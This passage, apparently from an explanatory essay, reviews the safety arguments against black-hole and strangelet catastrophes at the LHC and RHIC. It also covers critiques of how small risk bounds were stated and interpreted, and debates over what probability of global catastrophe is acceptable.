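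Luck can't explain why these stars have survived, because if the LHC could make dangerous black holes, cosmic rays would have put thousands of them into each star.

### Iron nuclei and magnetic fields

The number of black holes that cosmic rays would produce in a white dwarf depends on what the most energetic rays are made of. Heavy nuclei would produce fewer, because only one of their protons or neutrons takes part in making the hole. For D = 5 and holes of at least 14 TeV, Giddings and Mangano calculated that cosmic rays would produce 2.3 million black holes in a white dwarf per million years if they were all protons, and 7,300 if they were all iron.

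Some of those holes would cross only the star's outer layers and escape. For D = 7, only about 2% of the cosmic rays arrive steeply enough for the star to stop the holes they produce. Even if all the cosmic rays were iron nuclei, the star would still trap more than 5,000 holes in ten million years. When Giddings and Mangano also assumed that each collision loses half its energy before the hole forms, they still got more than 100 in 50 million years.

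Magnetic fields are the other difficulty, because a charged particle radiates energy as a field bends its path. If a white dwarf has a field of a million gauss, a proton approaching at right angles to the magnetic axis reaches the surface with at most about 4×10¹⁸ eV. This limit rises steeply as the field weakens, so the chosen stars have fields of at most a few hundred thousand gauss.

Giddings and Mangano also sketched an argument that avoids the problem of magnetic fields. Some cosmic rays would hit interstellar gas on their way to a star and make neutral black holes there, which no magnetic field can deflect. If the cosmic rays were all iron, about 100 of these black holes would reach a white dwarf in 100 million years. If D were 5 or 6, they should already have destroyed Sirius B, a white dwarf of one solar mass that is about 120 million years old. Giddings and Mangano offered this argument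 as a starting point for further work, since they had only estimated the amount of gas.

For D = 8 and above, white dwarfs can't stop the heaviest black holes, so the only direct evidence comes from neutron stars. Neutron stars can stop almost anything, but even the weakest known magnetic fields around them, about 100 million gauss, keep out most of the useful cosmic rays. Giddings and Mangano therefore considered neutron stars with a close companion. Cosmic rays hitting the companion would make neutral black holes, some of which would reach the neutron star. If a tenth of the cosmic rays were protons, about five 14 TeV black holes would arrive per million years of full exposure, and known systems have had the equivalent of at least two million years of full exposure. A shortage of protons would weaken this argument, but for D = 8 and above the Earth is safe for 100 billion years in any case.

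Later measurements have made a shortage of protons more likely. In 2008 Giddings and Mangano expected the highest-energy cosmic rays to be mostly light nuclei. The Pierre Auger Observatory has since found that the nuclei become steadily heavier above about 2×10¹⁸ eV. IceCube, a neutrino detector in the Antarctic ice, reported in 2025 that protons probably make up less than about 70% of cosmic rays above 3×10¹⁹ eV, assuming their sources were more common in the past, as star formation was. The white dwarf argument still holds because it already allowed for cosmic rays of pure iron. The argument from neutron stars with companions is now weaker, though the most useful protons have energies around 5×10¹⁸ eV, where Auger still detects a mixture that includes light nuclei.

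Neutrinos can also reach neutron stars, because they have no charge and magnetic fields don't deflect them. Giddings and Mangano calculated that even a very low flux would produce thousands of black holes per million years. They didn't rely on this, partly because nobody had detected neutrinos of the necessary energy. KM3NeT, a detector in the Mediterranean, recorded one in February 2023 at roughly 2×10¹⁷ eV. A collision between such a neutrino and a proton has a centre-of-mass energy of about 20 TeV, more than the LHC's. One event can't establish a flux, and IceCube has detected nothing as energetic in a much longer search. But the flux that Giddings and Mangano assumed is still cautious, because it is about a thousand times lower than IceCube's upper limit.

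### Plaga's glowing black hole

Giddings and Mangano had considered two possibilities, that a black hole evaporates at once or that it never radiates. Plaga (2008), in *On the potential catastrophic risk from metastable quantum-black holes*, proposed a third, in which a small hole radiates very weakly and brightens as it grows. He took the idea from a published model by Roberto Casadio and Benjamin Harms, in which the hole's power output is proportional to its mass up to a threshold, above which the usual formula applies.

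In Plaga's example, the threshold is 190,000 kilograms. A captured hole would reach the size of an atom in 0.15 milliseconds and a mass of one kilogram about two milliseconds later. It would then radiate 5×10¹⁶ watts, a third of the power the Earth receives from the Sun. The radiation would push away just enough infalling matter to keep the hole's mass steady, and the hole would heat the Earth indefinitely. Near the surface, its effect would resemble a 12-megaton explosion every second, so Plaga thought the disaster might also be confined to CERN and its surroundings.

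The same black hole would barely affect a white dwarf. Plaga calculated that a hole at the star's centre would add about a ten-thousandth to the energy the star already gives off as it cools. Old white dwarfs could therefore exist even if such holes did. In this hypothetical case, the argument from dense stars would fail, because it assumes that whatever ruins the Earth also destroys a white dwarf.

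Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Comments on claimed risk from metastable black holes*, replied that Plaga's figure for the power was too high by a factor of 10²³. The standard formula, which depends on the black hole's radius, gives about 0.1 microwatts for his hole of radius 10⁻⁷ metres. They argued that he had used the ordinary relation between mass and radius where it doesn't hold, since under ordinary gravity a hole of that mass would be at least a trillion times smaller. His calculation therefore made the hole far brighter than normal, although the scenario was supposed to suppress its radiation.

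Plaga answered that he had never used the standard formula, and that the Casadio and Harms model has a different one. Both sides were right about the arithmetic. Plaga's black hole is dim compared with an ordinary one of the same mass but extremely bright compared with a standard one of the same size. An ordinary hot surface of that size would have to be hotter than a billion degrees to emit that much power, while Hawking's formula gives a temperature of a few thousand degrees.

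The dispute is over whether the alternative model applies to a black hole weighing a kilogram. The model uses a more careful way of counting energy, which matters when one emitted particle carries off a large share of the hole's mass. For a one-kilogram hole that share is negligible, and Giddings and Mangano called a large difference at that size implausible. Their argument seems the better one, though it is a judgement about an untested theory, and they deferred a fuller explanation.

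The model's creators also disagreed with Plaga. Casadio, Fabi and Harms (2009), in *Possibility of Catastrophic Black Hole Growth in the Warped Brane-World Scenario*, solved the equations for a hole's mass and momentum as it travels through the Earth. They agreed that it might last long enough to leave the LHC, but found that it would evaporate before it grew large. Their result depends on the threshold mass, and they used values far below Plaga's. Plaga replied that growth becomes catastrophic if the threshold mass is above about 13,000 kilograms. By Casadio and colleagues' formula, it exceeds that figure if the extra dimension is larger than about 15 micrometres, and experiments then allowed up to 44. They had therefore shown that the model is safe for only part of its range.

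Koch and colleagues had meanwhile checked the safety argument by sorting black holes according to whether they radiate strongly, weakly or not at all. In every case they found either that the hole evaporates or that cosmic rays rule out any danger. They also considered an effect that Giddings and Mangano had left out of their main estimate. Once a hole has caught one quark of a proton, the strong nuclear force may drag in much of the rest, so the hole would gain mass and slow down faster. For weakly radiating holes, however, they relied on showing that stars would stop them. That doesn't answer Plaga, who accepted that stars would stop the holes but denied that this would harm the stars.

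Plaga raised a separate objection that Giddings and Mangano's reply didn't address. Giddings and Mangano had assumed that a black hole has at least three times the mass at which gravity becomes strong, because nobody can reliably calculate how a lighter one behaves. In Johnson's summary, this may be a good assumption for research but not for assessing the risk of a disaster. A lighter hole might interact more weakly than expected and pass through a white dwarf. For D = 6, a white dwarf of 1.2 solar masses has about six times the material needed to stop a 14 TeV hole, so a tenfold weaker interaction would let the hole through. There is no particular reason to expect an interaction that weak, but the argument doesn't rule it out.

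Plaga suggested precautions for running the LHC and did not ask CERN to abandon it. He proposed raising the collision energy by no more than about a factor of two at a time, checking for signs of danger at each step, and using the detectors to look for long-lived black holes so that operators could stop the machine if any appeared. CERN was planning to start at more than five times the energy of any earlier collider, though technical problems later reduced this to 3.5 times.

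His scenario predicts an obvious disaster within milliseconds of a hole's capture, so the LHC's years of operation are good evidence against it. The white dwarfs are still needed to argue against a hole that takes tens of thousands of years to grow, because the LHC's record is no evidence against one.

### Rössler's claims

In 2008, Otto Rössler, a chaos theorist at the University of Tübingen, argued from his own reading of Einstein's equations that black holes can neither evaporate nor carry charge, and that one from the LHC might consume the Earth in about four years. He started from the premise that light takes an infinite time to travel between a black hole's horizon and a distant observer, and inferred that the horizon is infinitely far away.

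The relativity theorists Domenico Giulini and Hermann Nicolai replied that he had misunderstood general relativity. The infinite time is a familiar result of comparing a distant observer's clock with clocks near the horizon. Someone falling in crosses a finite distance in a finite time. Using a different measure of distance can't change what the black hole emits, and Hawking's calculation already applies to that black hole.

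Even if Rössler had been right about evaporation and charge, the black hole would have been stable and neutral, as Giddings and Mangano had assumed from the start. If it could consume the Earth in four years, by their ratio it would consume a white dwarf in about two hours.

### What the LHC has ruled out

Experiments at the LHC have looked for black holes that decay as Hawking predicted, in a spray of many energetic particles, but have found none. In 2018 the CMS detector team excluded such holes with masses up to about 10 TeV in some models. A stable, neutral hole would fly out of the detector unseen, and only an imbalance in the momentum of the other particles would reveal it.

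Limits on the extra dimensions themselves are more useful, because they don't depend on how a black hole decays. In 2021 the team at ATLAS, the LHC's other large general-purpose detector, reported on collisions in which energy might have escaped into extra dimensions. The results imply that gravity becomes strong only at energies above about 11 TeV if there are two extra dimensions, and above about 6 TeV if there are six. Giddings and Mangano had worked with values below 5 TeV. They assumed that making a black hole takes at least three times the energy at which gravity becomes strong. Under the new limits, the lightest black hole would have a mass of almost 18 TeV even with six extra dimensions, which is out of the LHC's reach.

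The ATLAS limits don't apply to warped dimensions, so the safety argument for D = 5 still depends on white dwarfs. The limits also don't rule out the very light black holes in Plaga's second objection, whose behaviour nobody knows how to calculate.

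## Whether a very small calculated probability can be trusted

The safety arguments produced very small numbers of different kinds. The 10⁻⁵ that Jaffe and colleagues got from the Moon's survival is a risk bound, meaning that the chance of a disaster at RHIC is at most one in 100,000 and could be zero. Their 2×10⁻³⁵, from a model in which particles stick together, is a rough estimate of how likely RHIC was to make a dangerous strangelet. Neither number includes the chance that the reasoning behind it is mistaken. The estimate is 30 orders of magnitude smaller, but a careful reader might trust the bound more because the estimate relies on a long extrapolation from light nuclei.

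In *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, Johnson (2017) warned that the public may mistake an upper bound on a risk for the risk itself. He recounts that Martin Rees put the chance of a disaster at the LHC at no more than one in 50 million, the same figure as Dar, De Rújula and Heinz's bound for RHIC. John Ellis of CERN then got a statement in which Rees said he had never made an estimate and didn't believe there was any risk.

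It is a mistake to treat an upper bound on the risk as proof of safety. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) proposes that anyone who wants to rely on a bound alone should ask whether they would go ahead if they knew the true risk was equal to it. If they would not, the bound isn't enough by itself, though it may still help alongside other arguments.

### How physicists misread their own bounds

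The first version of the RHIC review, from October 1999, expressed its results from the Moon as numbers of strangelets rather than probabilities. Jaffe and colleagues supposed that RHIC would make one dangerous strangelet in ten years, and worked out how many such strangelets cosmic rays should then have made on the Moon. If iron collisions at RHIC's energy were a fair comparison, about 10,000 would have survived there. If gold hitting iron at the lower energy of the AGS was the fair comparison, about 50,000 would have. They wrote that, since the Moon still exists, these cases left "a comfortable margin of error".

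Kent calculated that the Moon's survival can't exclude a 1 in 10,000 risk at RHIC. If one strangelet at RHIC corresponds to 10,000 on the Moon, then one on the Moon corresponds to a 1 in 10,000 chance of one at RHIC. He wrote that no sane person would try to reassure the public with such a figure when the danger was the destruction of the Earth, and he suspected that the reviewers had been confused.

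In a note added in 2015, he guessed what the confusion was. If the Moon should have received N dangerous strangelets, its chance of surviving is e⁻ᴺ. The table applies this formula to the iron collisions.

| Dangerous strangelets expected at RHIC | Expected on the Moon so far | Chance that the Moon would still exist |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 1 in 10⁴³⁴³ |
| 0.01 | 100 | 1 in 3×10⁴³ |
| 0.001 | 10 | 1 in 22,000 |
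| 0.0001 | 1 | 37% |
| 0.00001 | 0.1 | 90% |

RHIC's defenders had to exclude small risks as well as near-certain disaster. Kent thought the reviewers might have stopped at the first row, which looks overwhelmingly reassuring, but the reassurance quickly disappears at smaller risks because they reduce the exponent. At a risk of 1 in 10,000, the Moon had a 37% (1/e) chance of surviving. Its survival is hardly a surprise, and reduces the odds of that level of risk, relative to no risk, by less than a factor of three.

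Dar and colleagues made a similar slip when they wrote that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years. They knew the difference between a bound and an estimate, and said they were deliberately overstating the danger. But if the risk were as high as their bound allowed, RHIC would make one dangerous strangelet on average in 500 million years, and the Earth would have only a 37% chance of surviving such a run. They had shown that a ten-year run carried a risk of at most 2×10⁻⁸, provided their assumptions held. Kent pointed this out to them in January 2000.

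The RHIC reviewers had repeated the mistake by calling this limit "a factor of 10⁸ below the value required for the safety of RHIC". At that required value, RHIC would probably make a dangerous strangelet.

After Kent's criticism, the reviewers withdrew both this claim and the comfortable margin. In the revised version of 2000, they gave probabilities for RHIC's whole lifetime and declined to judge what level was acceptable. They also allowed for strangelets that would break up at RHIC, which tightened the two Moon bounds tenfold, to 10⁻⁵ and 2×10⁻⁶. They kept their conclusion that theory alone was enough to exclude a disaster, and in their summary they still called the risk "negligibly small" if one used the best available physics instead of worst-case assumptions.

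### The chance that the argument is wrong

Even a correctly stated number depends on the argument that produced it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, asked what someone should believe after reading a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. They let X stand for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound. The report gives only P(X|A), the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound. The probability that matters is

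P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A).

Suppose the argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a one in 1,000 chance of happening if it is. The chance that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens is then one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure of one in a billion. If the catastrophe did happen, a mistake in the report would be a much more likely explanation than a one-in-a-billion accident.

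The formula follows from the rules of probability, so only the numbers put into it can be disputed. The formula matters mainly for very small risks. A correction that raises a risk from 0.001% to 0.002% would raise a 10% risk only to 10.001%. Mistakes can also make a report overestimate a risk, but a probability of one in a billion can rise much further than it can fall.

The formula also applies to a claim that a disaster is impossible, because such a claim only sets P(X|A) to zero. According to Johnson, CERN's chief scientific officer, Jos Engelen, said in 2007 that its officials had been instructed to call the probability of a disaster zero, not very small. The wording also grew stronger as it passed up the organisation, although the evidence stayed the same. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano had found "no risk of any significance whatsoever" from black holes. CERN's safety group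 relied on their work and reported "no conceivable danger", and its Scientific Policy Committee then described the group's report as "proof".

CERN published no probability for a black-hole disaster, but Johnson reports that Mangano mentioned a figure below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk at Oxford in 2008. Johnson discusses the figure in his main text as if it were the chance of a disaster, but explains in a footnote that it was the chance that a particular white dwarf would have survived if the LHC could make dangerous black holes. An average of 92 trapped black holes is enough to make survival that unlikely, and Giddings and Mangano had calculated more than 100 under some of their most cautious assumptions.

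These are different probabilities, though one affects the other. If the astrophysics is right, someone who began with even odds that the LHC could make dangerous black holes should lower that probability to about 10⁻⁴⁰ after seeing that the star had survived.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the stated chance of a disaster is 10⁻⁴⁰ and that the argument behind it has a one in 1,000 chance of being wrong. If the argument is wrong and the chance of a disaster is then one in 1,000, the total chance is about one in a million. If the chance is then one in a billion, the total is about 10⁻¹². In both cases 10⁻⁴⁰ is far too small to affect the total, so lowering it to 10⁻⁸⁰ would make no difference. The stated figure would matter only if the chance of a disaster were below about 10⁻³⁷ even with the argument wrong.

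Ord and colleagues accepted that their own reasoning might also be flawed. But even if there were a 90% chance that readers should take safety reports at face value, the remaining 10% chance that they shouldn't would raise a reported risk of disaster from one in a billion to about one in ten million.

### How often careful work goes wrong

Nobody has measured how often safety assessments for physics experiments are wrong, so Ord and colleagues looked for indirect evidence. In a large database of biomedical papers, journals had retracted about 6 in every 100,000. A statistical model estimated that the rate would be between one in 1,000 and one in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. The raw rate has since risen. *Characteristics of retracted research papers before and during the COVID-19 pandemic* counts 14,717 retractions among 24.5 million papers from 1999 to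 2022, or about 60 in every 100,000. Some of these retractions were for misconduct rather than error, but many serious errors never lead to a retraction.

People also make mistakes in simple arithmetic when lives depend on it. Ord and colleagues estimated from studies of hospital drug charts that 1–2% of doses are wrong. They supposed that physicists are more careful, but not by many orders of magnitude, and thought one mistake per 1,000 simple calculations was a reasonable guess. They also cited a study of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which about 11% of the statistical results contained errors. *(Errors in statistical tests)3* describes how a later critic found that this study had itself used the wrong statistical model in a separate analysis of the last digits of published numbers.

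Johnson restated the 11% figure as one article in ten, which is not the same measure. *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)* found that about 10% of reported p-values (a standard measure of statistical significance) didn't match the rest of the published result. But half of the 16,695 articles had at least one mismatch, and 13% had one that the study classed as gross. A long argument likewise has many places where an error could occur, even if each step is reliable.

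Dar and colleagues' supernova argument takes about 30 steps, by Ord and colleagues' count. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the whole argument would have about a 0.3% chance of containing one. Dar and colleagues' bound on the risk was two in a billion for each year of RHIC's operation, so the chance of a mistake in even a single step would be much larger than the bound itself.

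Ord and colleagues divided possible mistakes into failures of theory, model and calculation. If calculation errors are independent of the rest, the chance that an argument is sound is P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C), where T, M and C mean that the theory is adequate, the model is adequate and the calculation is correct. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was a failure of theory, because nobody yet knew about radioactive heating. The 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test was a failure of model, because its designers understood the physics but left out reactions involving lithium-7. The bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 through a failure of calculation, when one program used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

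One example comes from the LHC itself, where a magnet assembly broke apart during a test in 2007. Fermilab, an American laboratory, had built the assembly, and Johnson reports that its director said his staff had missed "some very simple balance of forces". The designers had overlooked it, and nobody caught it in four engineering reviews between 1998 and 2002.

All this makes a failure rate far below one in 1,000 hard to defend for a complicated argument. But the data include errors of any size, and many errors would not change a safety argument's conclusion. Kent, for example, admitted in 2015 that he had been misstating one of the RHIC bounds by a factor of two. His correction seems to contain another error, because it gives 1 in 36,788 for a number that works out at about 1 in 27,000. Neither error affects his case, and an argument with a safety margin of a factor of 10²⁰ can still hold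 after many errors of this size.

The more serious danger is a mistake in the idea behind the calculation. When Dar and colleagues applied the traditional cosmic-ray argument to all the stars in the visible universe, they found an "astronomical" margin of safety. They then noticed that the strangelets' speed could reduce this margin to nothing. Similarly, the RHIC reviewers wrote in 1999 that strong gravitational effects at any accelerator were "a pipe dream" for the foreseeable future. Their arithmetic was right, but they had assumed ordinary gravity, and two years later two teams of theorists showed that the LHC might make black holes if space had hidden dimensions.

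The misread Moon bounds are a better example than the one Ord and colleagues chose from the colliders' history, because the reviewers themselves withdrew what they had written. Ord and colleagues wrote that RHIC had run for five years on the basis of a flawed safety report, until Tegmark and Bostrom noticed that it ignored observer selection effects. But allowing for those effects changes the bounds very little.

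### If the argument fails

The hardest number to estimate is P(X|not A), the chance of a disaster if the safety argument is wrong. To show its importance for the LHC, Ord and colleagues set a purely illustrative limit of 1,000 expected deaths, which allows a disaster probability of about 1.5×10⁻⁷. They also assumed that the safety argument had only a one in 10,000 chance of being wrong, which they thought generous. To stay within the limit, the chance of a disaster if the argument was wrong would have to be below 0.15%. They considered it overly bold to assume this without a substantive argument, and concluded that CERN's 2008 report should not be the final word on the LHC's safety.

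One reply, which Johnson also acknowledged, is that a bad argument for safety doesn't make a collider dangerous. If astronomers had mismeasured a white dwarf's magnetic field, one part of the safety argument about black holes would be weaker, but the LHC would be no more likely to make a black hole, and physicists would still expect any black hole to evaporate.

The size of P(X|not A) therefore depends on what counts as a failure. If any serious error counts, the argument might fail one time in ten, but nearly all the failures would be harmless. If a failure means that every line of argument for safety is wrong, it is much less likely, but disaster is much more likely when it happens. Combining the high failure rate from the first definition with the high chance of disaster from the second would exaggerate the risk. Ord and colleagues' retraction and error rates fit the first definition,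 so they should be paired with a low chance of disaster.

There are reasons to put the probability well below 0.15%. Even if the safety case contains a serious error, a dangerous black hole or strangelet would require several unlikely conditions to hold at once. *Epistemics (Part 10)*, a blog post about other disputed claims, states the general principle that an implausible claim without enough evidence deserves a low probability. But applying this principle to colliders means relying on theory to judge what is implausible, so it will persuade only people who already trust the theory fairly well.

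Another objection is that the formula would cast doubt on every tiny probability, since any calculation might be wrong. *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, an online essay that discusses both lotteries and the LHC, shows why some tiny probabilities survive this doubt. Even if someone has misunderstood how a lottery works, or the draw is rigged, a particular ticket holder's chance of winning remains tiny, because there is no reason to think the draw favours him over the many people with similar tickets. No such symmetry keeps the chance of a collider disaster low if the safety calculation is wrong.

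Ord and colleagues gave a similar answer about dropping a pencil. Nobody can prove that this won't destroy the world, but nobody knows of a mechanism by which it could, so not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to be fatal. Nima Arkani-Hamed, one of the theorists who proposed the hidden dimensions, made light of the worry by saying that the LHC had a minuscule chance of making dragons that might eat us. Quantum mechanics gives almost any event some minuscule probability. Johnson rightly called this a straw man, because the critics were worried about black holes that published theories said the LHC might really make. A specific mechanism justifies assigning a higher probability to disaster than we would for a pencil or a dragon, but it doesn't establish how much higher.

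### Arguments that fail together

The best way to reduce the chance of error is to add an argument that doesn't depend on the earlier ones. If two independent arguments each have a one in 1,000 chance of failing, the chance that both fail is one in a million. Ord and colleagues praised Giddings and Mangano's paper for this reason. It relied on three arguments, from evaporation, electric charge and dense stars, and all three would have to fail for a disaster to happen.

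Multiplying two arguments' chances of failure gives the chance that both fail only if the failures are independent. Suppose each argument has a one in 1,000 chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is one in a million. But if the arguments share assumptions, so that the second fails one time in ten when the first has failed, the chance is one in 10,000. Adding more arguments of the same kind might hardly reduce it.

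Evaporation and loss of charge are an unusual case because a failure of both predictions together would help the safety argument. Black holes would then be stable but charged, and the simple cosmic-ray argument covers those.

Kent noted that the theoretical and cosmic-ray arguments about strangelets are not independent, since a mistake in the theory could also undermine the cosmic-ray bounds. The Moon and supernova bounds both depend on how strongly strangelets hold together and how fast they can move without breaking up. A physicist who was badly wrong about strange matter could be wrong about these properties as well as about whether a collision can make strangelets. The abundance of cosmic rays and the number of supernovae are separate evidence, but they give a bound only when combined with the theory.

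Ord and colleagues recommended that other people repeat the calculations and that a team of critics challenge the team arguing for safety. They also suggested testing the theory on smaller, more common events, where a mistake would show up. The LHC's measurements of light nuclei provide such a test for strangelets, because the safety argument applies the same thermal model to larger objects.

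## How small a risk to everyone is small enough

Even if we knew the exact probability that an experiment would cause a disaster, someone would still have to decide how small it must be for the experiment to go ahead. An early limit for this kind of risk, three in a million, dates from the Second World War. Arthur Compton, the physicist who directed the atomic bomb project's laboratory in Chicago, reportedly set it.

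### Compton's three in a million

In 1942 Edward Teller asked a small group of physicists at Berkeley whether an atomic bomb might set fire to the air. Two nitrogen nuclei can fuse into carbon and oxygen and release energy, so a hot enough explosion might start a reaction that spreads through the air. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon lead the Los Alamos laboratory, took the worry to Compton. Hans Bethe, who later led the laboratory's theory division, worked on the problem and found ignition incredibly unlikely. This is Bethe's account, from a 1991 interview that Horgan published in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*.

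Emil Konopinski, C. Marvin and Teller set out the full analysis in a 1946 Los Alamos report. They compared the energy that burning nitrogen would produce with the energy that the hot air would lose as radiation. Where the physics was uncertain, they chose the more dangerous assumption, for example that nitrogen nuclei react whenever they touch. The losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature, though by a factor of less than three in the worst case. Reaching that worst case would have required the complete fission of more than a thousand tonnes of bomb material, to heat a ball of air 57 metres in radius.

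The report gave no probability of a catastrophe. Kent notes that it left open a "distant probability" of some more complicated kind of burning, and that it called for further work because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

The novelist Pearl Buck made the figure of three in a million public in a 1959 magazine article, which Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes. Buck wrote that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. She also quoted him as saying it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. The two statements are hard to reconcile, since any limit above zero accepts some risk.

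Bethe rejected Compton's number. In 1976, after another scientist repeated it in print, he replied that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". When Kent asked about it in 2000, Bethe answered through a colleague that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large". He had told Horgan that Compton never saw the calculations. Still, Bethe (1946) called public concern about a chain reaction "very well taken" and said that scientists had to examine it in detail.

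Kent agreed that no meaningful calculation could have produced such a figure. He still thought Compton had probably said it, because he knew of no attempt by Compton to correct Buck, and anyone falsely accused of risking humanity's survival would have had good reason to object. If so, Compton regarded three in a million as roughly the most that anyone should risk, even for a decisive weapon in a world war.

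One way to judge such a limit is to calculate the expected deaths by multiplying the probability by the number of people who would die. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so Compton's limit allowed about 7,000 expected deaths.

### A bound that allows 120 deaths

Kent applied the same calculation to the strangelet bounds for RHIC, using a world population of six billion.

| Evidence for the bound | Highest risk it allows over ten years | Expected deaths at that risk |
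|---|---|---|
| The Moon: iron hitting iron at the AGS's energy | 2×10⁻¹¹ | 0.12 |
| Supernovae: fast destruction of the Earth | 2×10⁻⁸ | 120 |
| Supernovae and starlight: slow destruction | 2×10⁻⁶ | 12,000 |
| The Moon: gold hitting iron at the AGS's energy | 2×10⁻⁶ | 12,000 |
| The Moon: iron hitting iron at RHIC's energy | 10⁻⁵ | 60,000 |

Like the bounds, these death tolls are upper limits. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz had called their bound of 2×10⁻⁸ "safe and stringent", and Kent asked whether it was.

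He asked readers to imagine that RHIC was certain to kill exactly 120 members of the public, perhaps through a radiation hazard. He was sure that no government would have authorised it, and guessed that most people would set the limit below ten deaths. This is hard to dispute, since few people would accept 120 deaths among bystanders in order to study quark-gluon plasma. Big construction projects sometimes kill workers, but those workers chose to take the job.

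Kent then had to show that a one in 50 million chance of killing all six billion people is at least as bad as 120 certain deaths. He derived this from two standard assumptions in risk analysis. One is that each additional death is at least as bad as the one before, so six billion deaths are at least 50 million times as bad as 120. The other is that a gamble is at least as bad as its average outcome, which is why people buy insurance even though the insurer expects to profit.

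The supernova bound therefore isn't enough by itself to justify running RHIC. Kent argued that for the risk to be negligible, expected deaths must be well below one, so the probability of catastrophe must be well below one in six billion. Only the most favourable Moon bound comes close, and even that allows a risk equivalent to a one in eight chance of killing somebody.

Alvaro De Rújula, who had helped to derive the supernova bound and was by then leading CERN's safety panel, told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. He would have been right if Kent had been forecasting deaths, but his remark doesn't answer Kent's question, which was only whether the bound was reassuring without support from theory.

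### Does the multiplication make sense?

A better objection is that expected deaths are a strange way to think about very small probabilities. Most people ignore a one in 50 million chance of dying, and it isn't obvious why they should worry about it just because six billion people face it together.

Suppose instead that a factory exposes each of six billion people to a separate one in 50 million chance of death. About 120 of them will die, and the factory's owners can't defend themselves by saying that each victim faced a tiny risk. A collider at the supernova bound exposes each person to the same chance, but almost certainly nobody dies, because the only way anyone dies is if everyone does. This gamble also puts at stake everything that would outlast 120 deaths, including other species and the record of human culture, though some people might prefer it because it will probably turn out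 well. Kent's comparison seems right, at least for risks of this size.

Kapusta raised a different difficulty by comparing a one in five million risk with a lottery. If five million tickets cost a dollar each and the jackpot is $100 million, the average return is 20 to 1, and many people would like those odds. Somebody is guaranteed to win this lottery eventually, but RHIC might never destroy the Earth however long it ran, because the one in five million figure partly reflects doubt about whether the laws of nature allow dangerous strangelets.

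In *Might a laboratory experiment destroy planet Earth?*, Calogero (2001) distinguished two kinds of probability. He pointed out that dangerous strangelets either can exist or can't, so with complete knowledge the probability that they can would be one or zero. But if they can, and a collision has enough matter to make one, the chance of making it is a real quantum probability, which may be tiny but is never exactly zero.

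This matters less for the decision to switch on than Kapusta's comparison suggests. Someone who thinks there is a one in five million chance that the laws of nature make RHIC deadly has as much reason for caution as someone facing a machine that would cause the same disaster at random with the same probability. But research can reduce uncertainty about the laws of nature before the experiment runs. Kent thought that more theoretical work, perhaps with a cautious programme of preliminary experiments, could almost certainly have tightened the RHIC bounds a great deal.

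### A limit borrowed from nuclear waste

Kent also looked for a limit in existing policy. In Britain, the National Radiological Protection Board required the risk of serious harm from a solid nuclear waste site to stay below 10⁻⁵ a year, and required operators to keep looking for improvements until the risk was below 10⁻⁶. These figures applied to the people most at risk, usually between a few and a few hundred. A typical accident covered by these rules would kill fewer than ten people.

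Kent summarised this as a rule against running a risk above 10⁻⁶ a year of killing about five people. Killing all six billion people would cause 1.2 billion times as many deaths, so keeping the expected deaths the same requires a probability 1.2 billion times smaller, about 10⁻¹⁵ a year. He argued that an acceptable risk of killing everyone should be well below that.

Kent's step from five people to six billion can be challenged, because a rule that protects the people most at risk can be read as a limit on each person's own chance of harm, however many others share the risk. The limit for a collider would then also be 10⁻⁶ a year, and the supernova bound of 2×10⁻⁹ a year would easily meet it. Kent's reading makes better sense for a catastrophe, since no regulator writing rules for a waste site meant to permit a one in a million yearly chance of human extinction. But the rules don't state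 how the limit should change as the number of victims grows, so Kent supplied that himself from the argument about expected deaths.

The choice of nuclear waste policy also makes the limit very strict. Allowing RHIC no more than one expected death in ten years would give a limit of about 1.7×10⁻¹¹ a year, and the waste rule is about 17,000 times stricter. A different area of safety policy would have given a different limit. Kent claimed only that relying on the RHIC bounds alone would be inconsistent with at least some established policy, and the comparison supports that claim.

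Johnson (2016), in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, found a similar contrast in the United States. The Environmental Protection Agency and the Food and Drug Administration often act when a private company's product or activity has a one in a million chance of killing a single person. The Department of Energy ran RHIC after reviewers put the chance of killing everyone in the world at no more than one in 10,000, which Johnson equated with more than 700,000 deaths. The reviewers had lowered that limit tenfold by the time collisions began in the summer of 2000, but the new limit is still equivalent to about 70,000 deaths.

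### Counting people who haven't been born

Extinction would also prevent all future generations from living. Kent supposed that the Earth could support about ten billion people at a time for another billion years, with each person living a hundred years. That makes 10¹⁷ lives, ten million times as many as are alive at once. Giving each of these lives equal weight lowers his limit from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻²² a year.

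Kent found some support in the radiation rules, under which people in the future must get at least as much protection as people alive now. But those rules protect people who will exist, whereas if everyone dies, the loss is that future people never live. Someone can accept the rule about radioactive waste without believing that an unborn person's missing life counts like a death. Kent admitted that it is hard to say who suffers this loss, and suggested that readers ask themselves whether killing everyone would be far worse than killing almost everyone. The number of immediate deaths would be nearly the same, so anyone who answers yes probably places a high value on the future. He didn't know which answer most people would give.

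Some of the physicists' bounds meet even these limits. The bound on vacuum decay from RHIC, 2×10⁻³⁶ if iron is a fair substitute for gold, is far below both. For lead collisions at the LHC, the bound of roughly 6×10⁻²⁰ meets the limit of 10⁻¹⁵ but not the limit of 10⁻²². None of the strangelet bounds from the Moon or supernovae is close to either limit.

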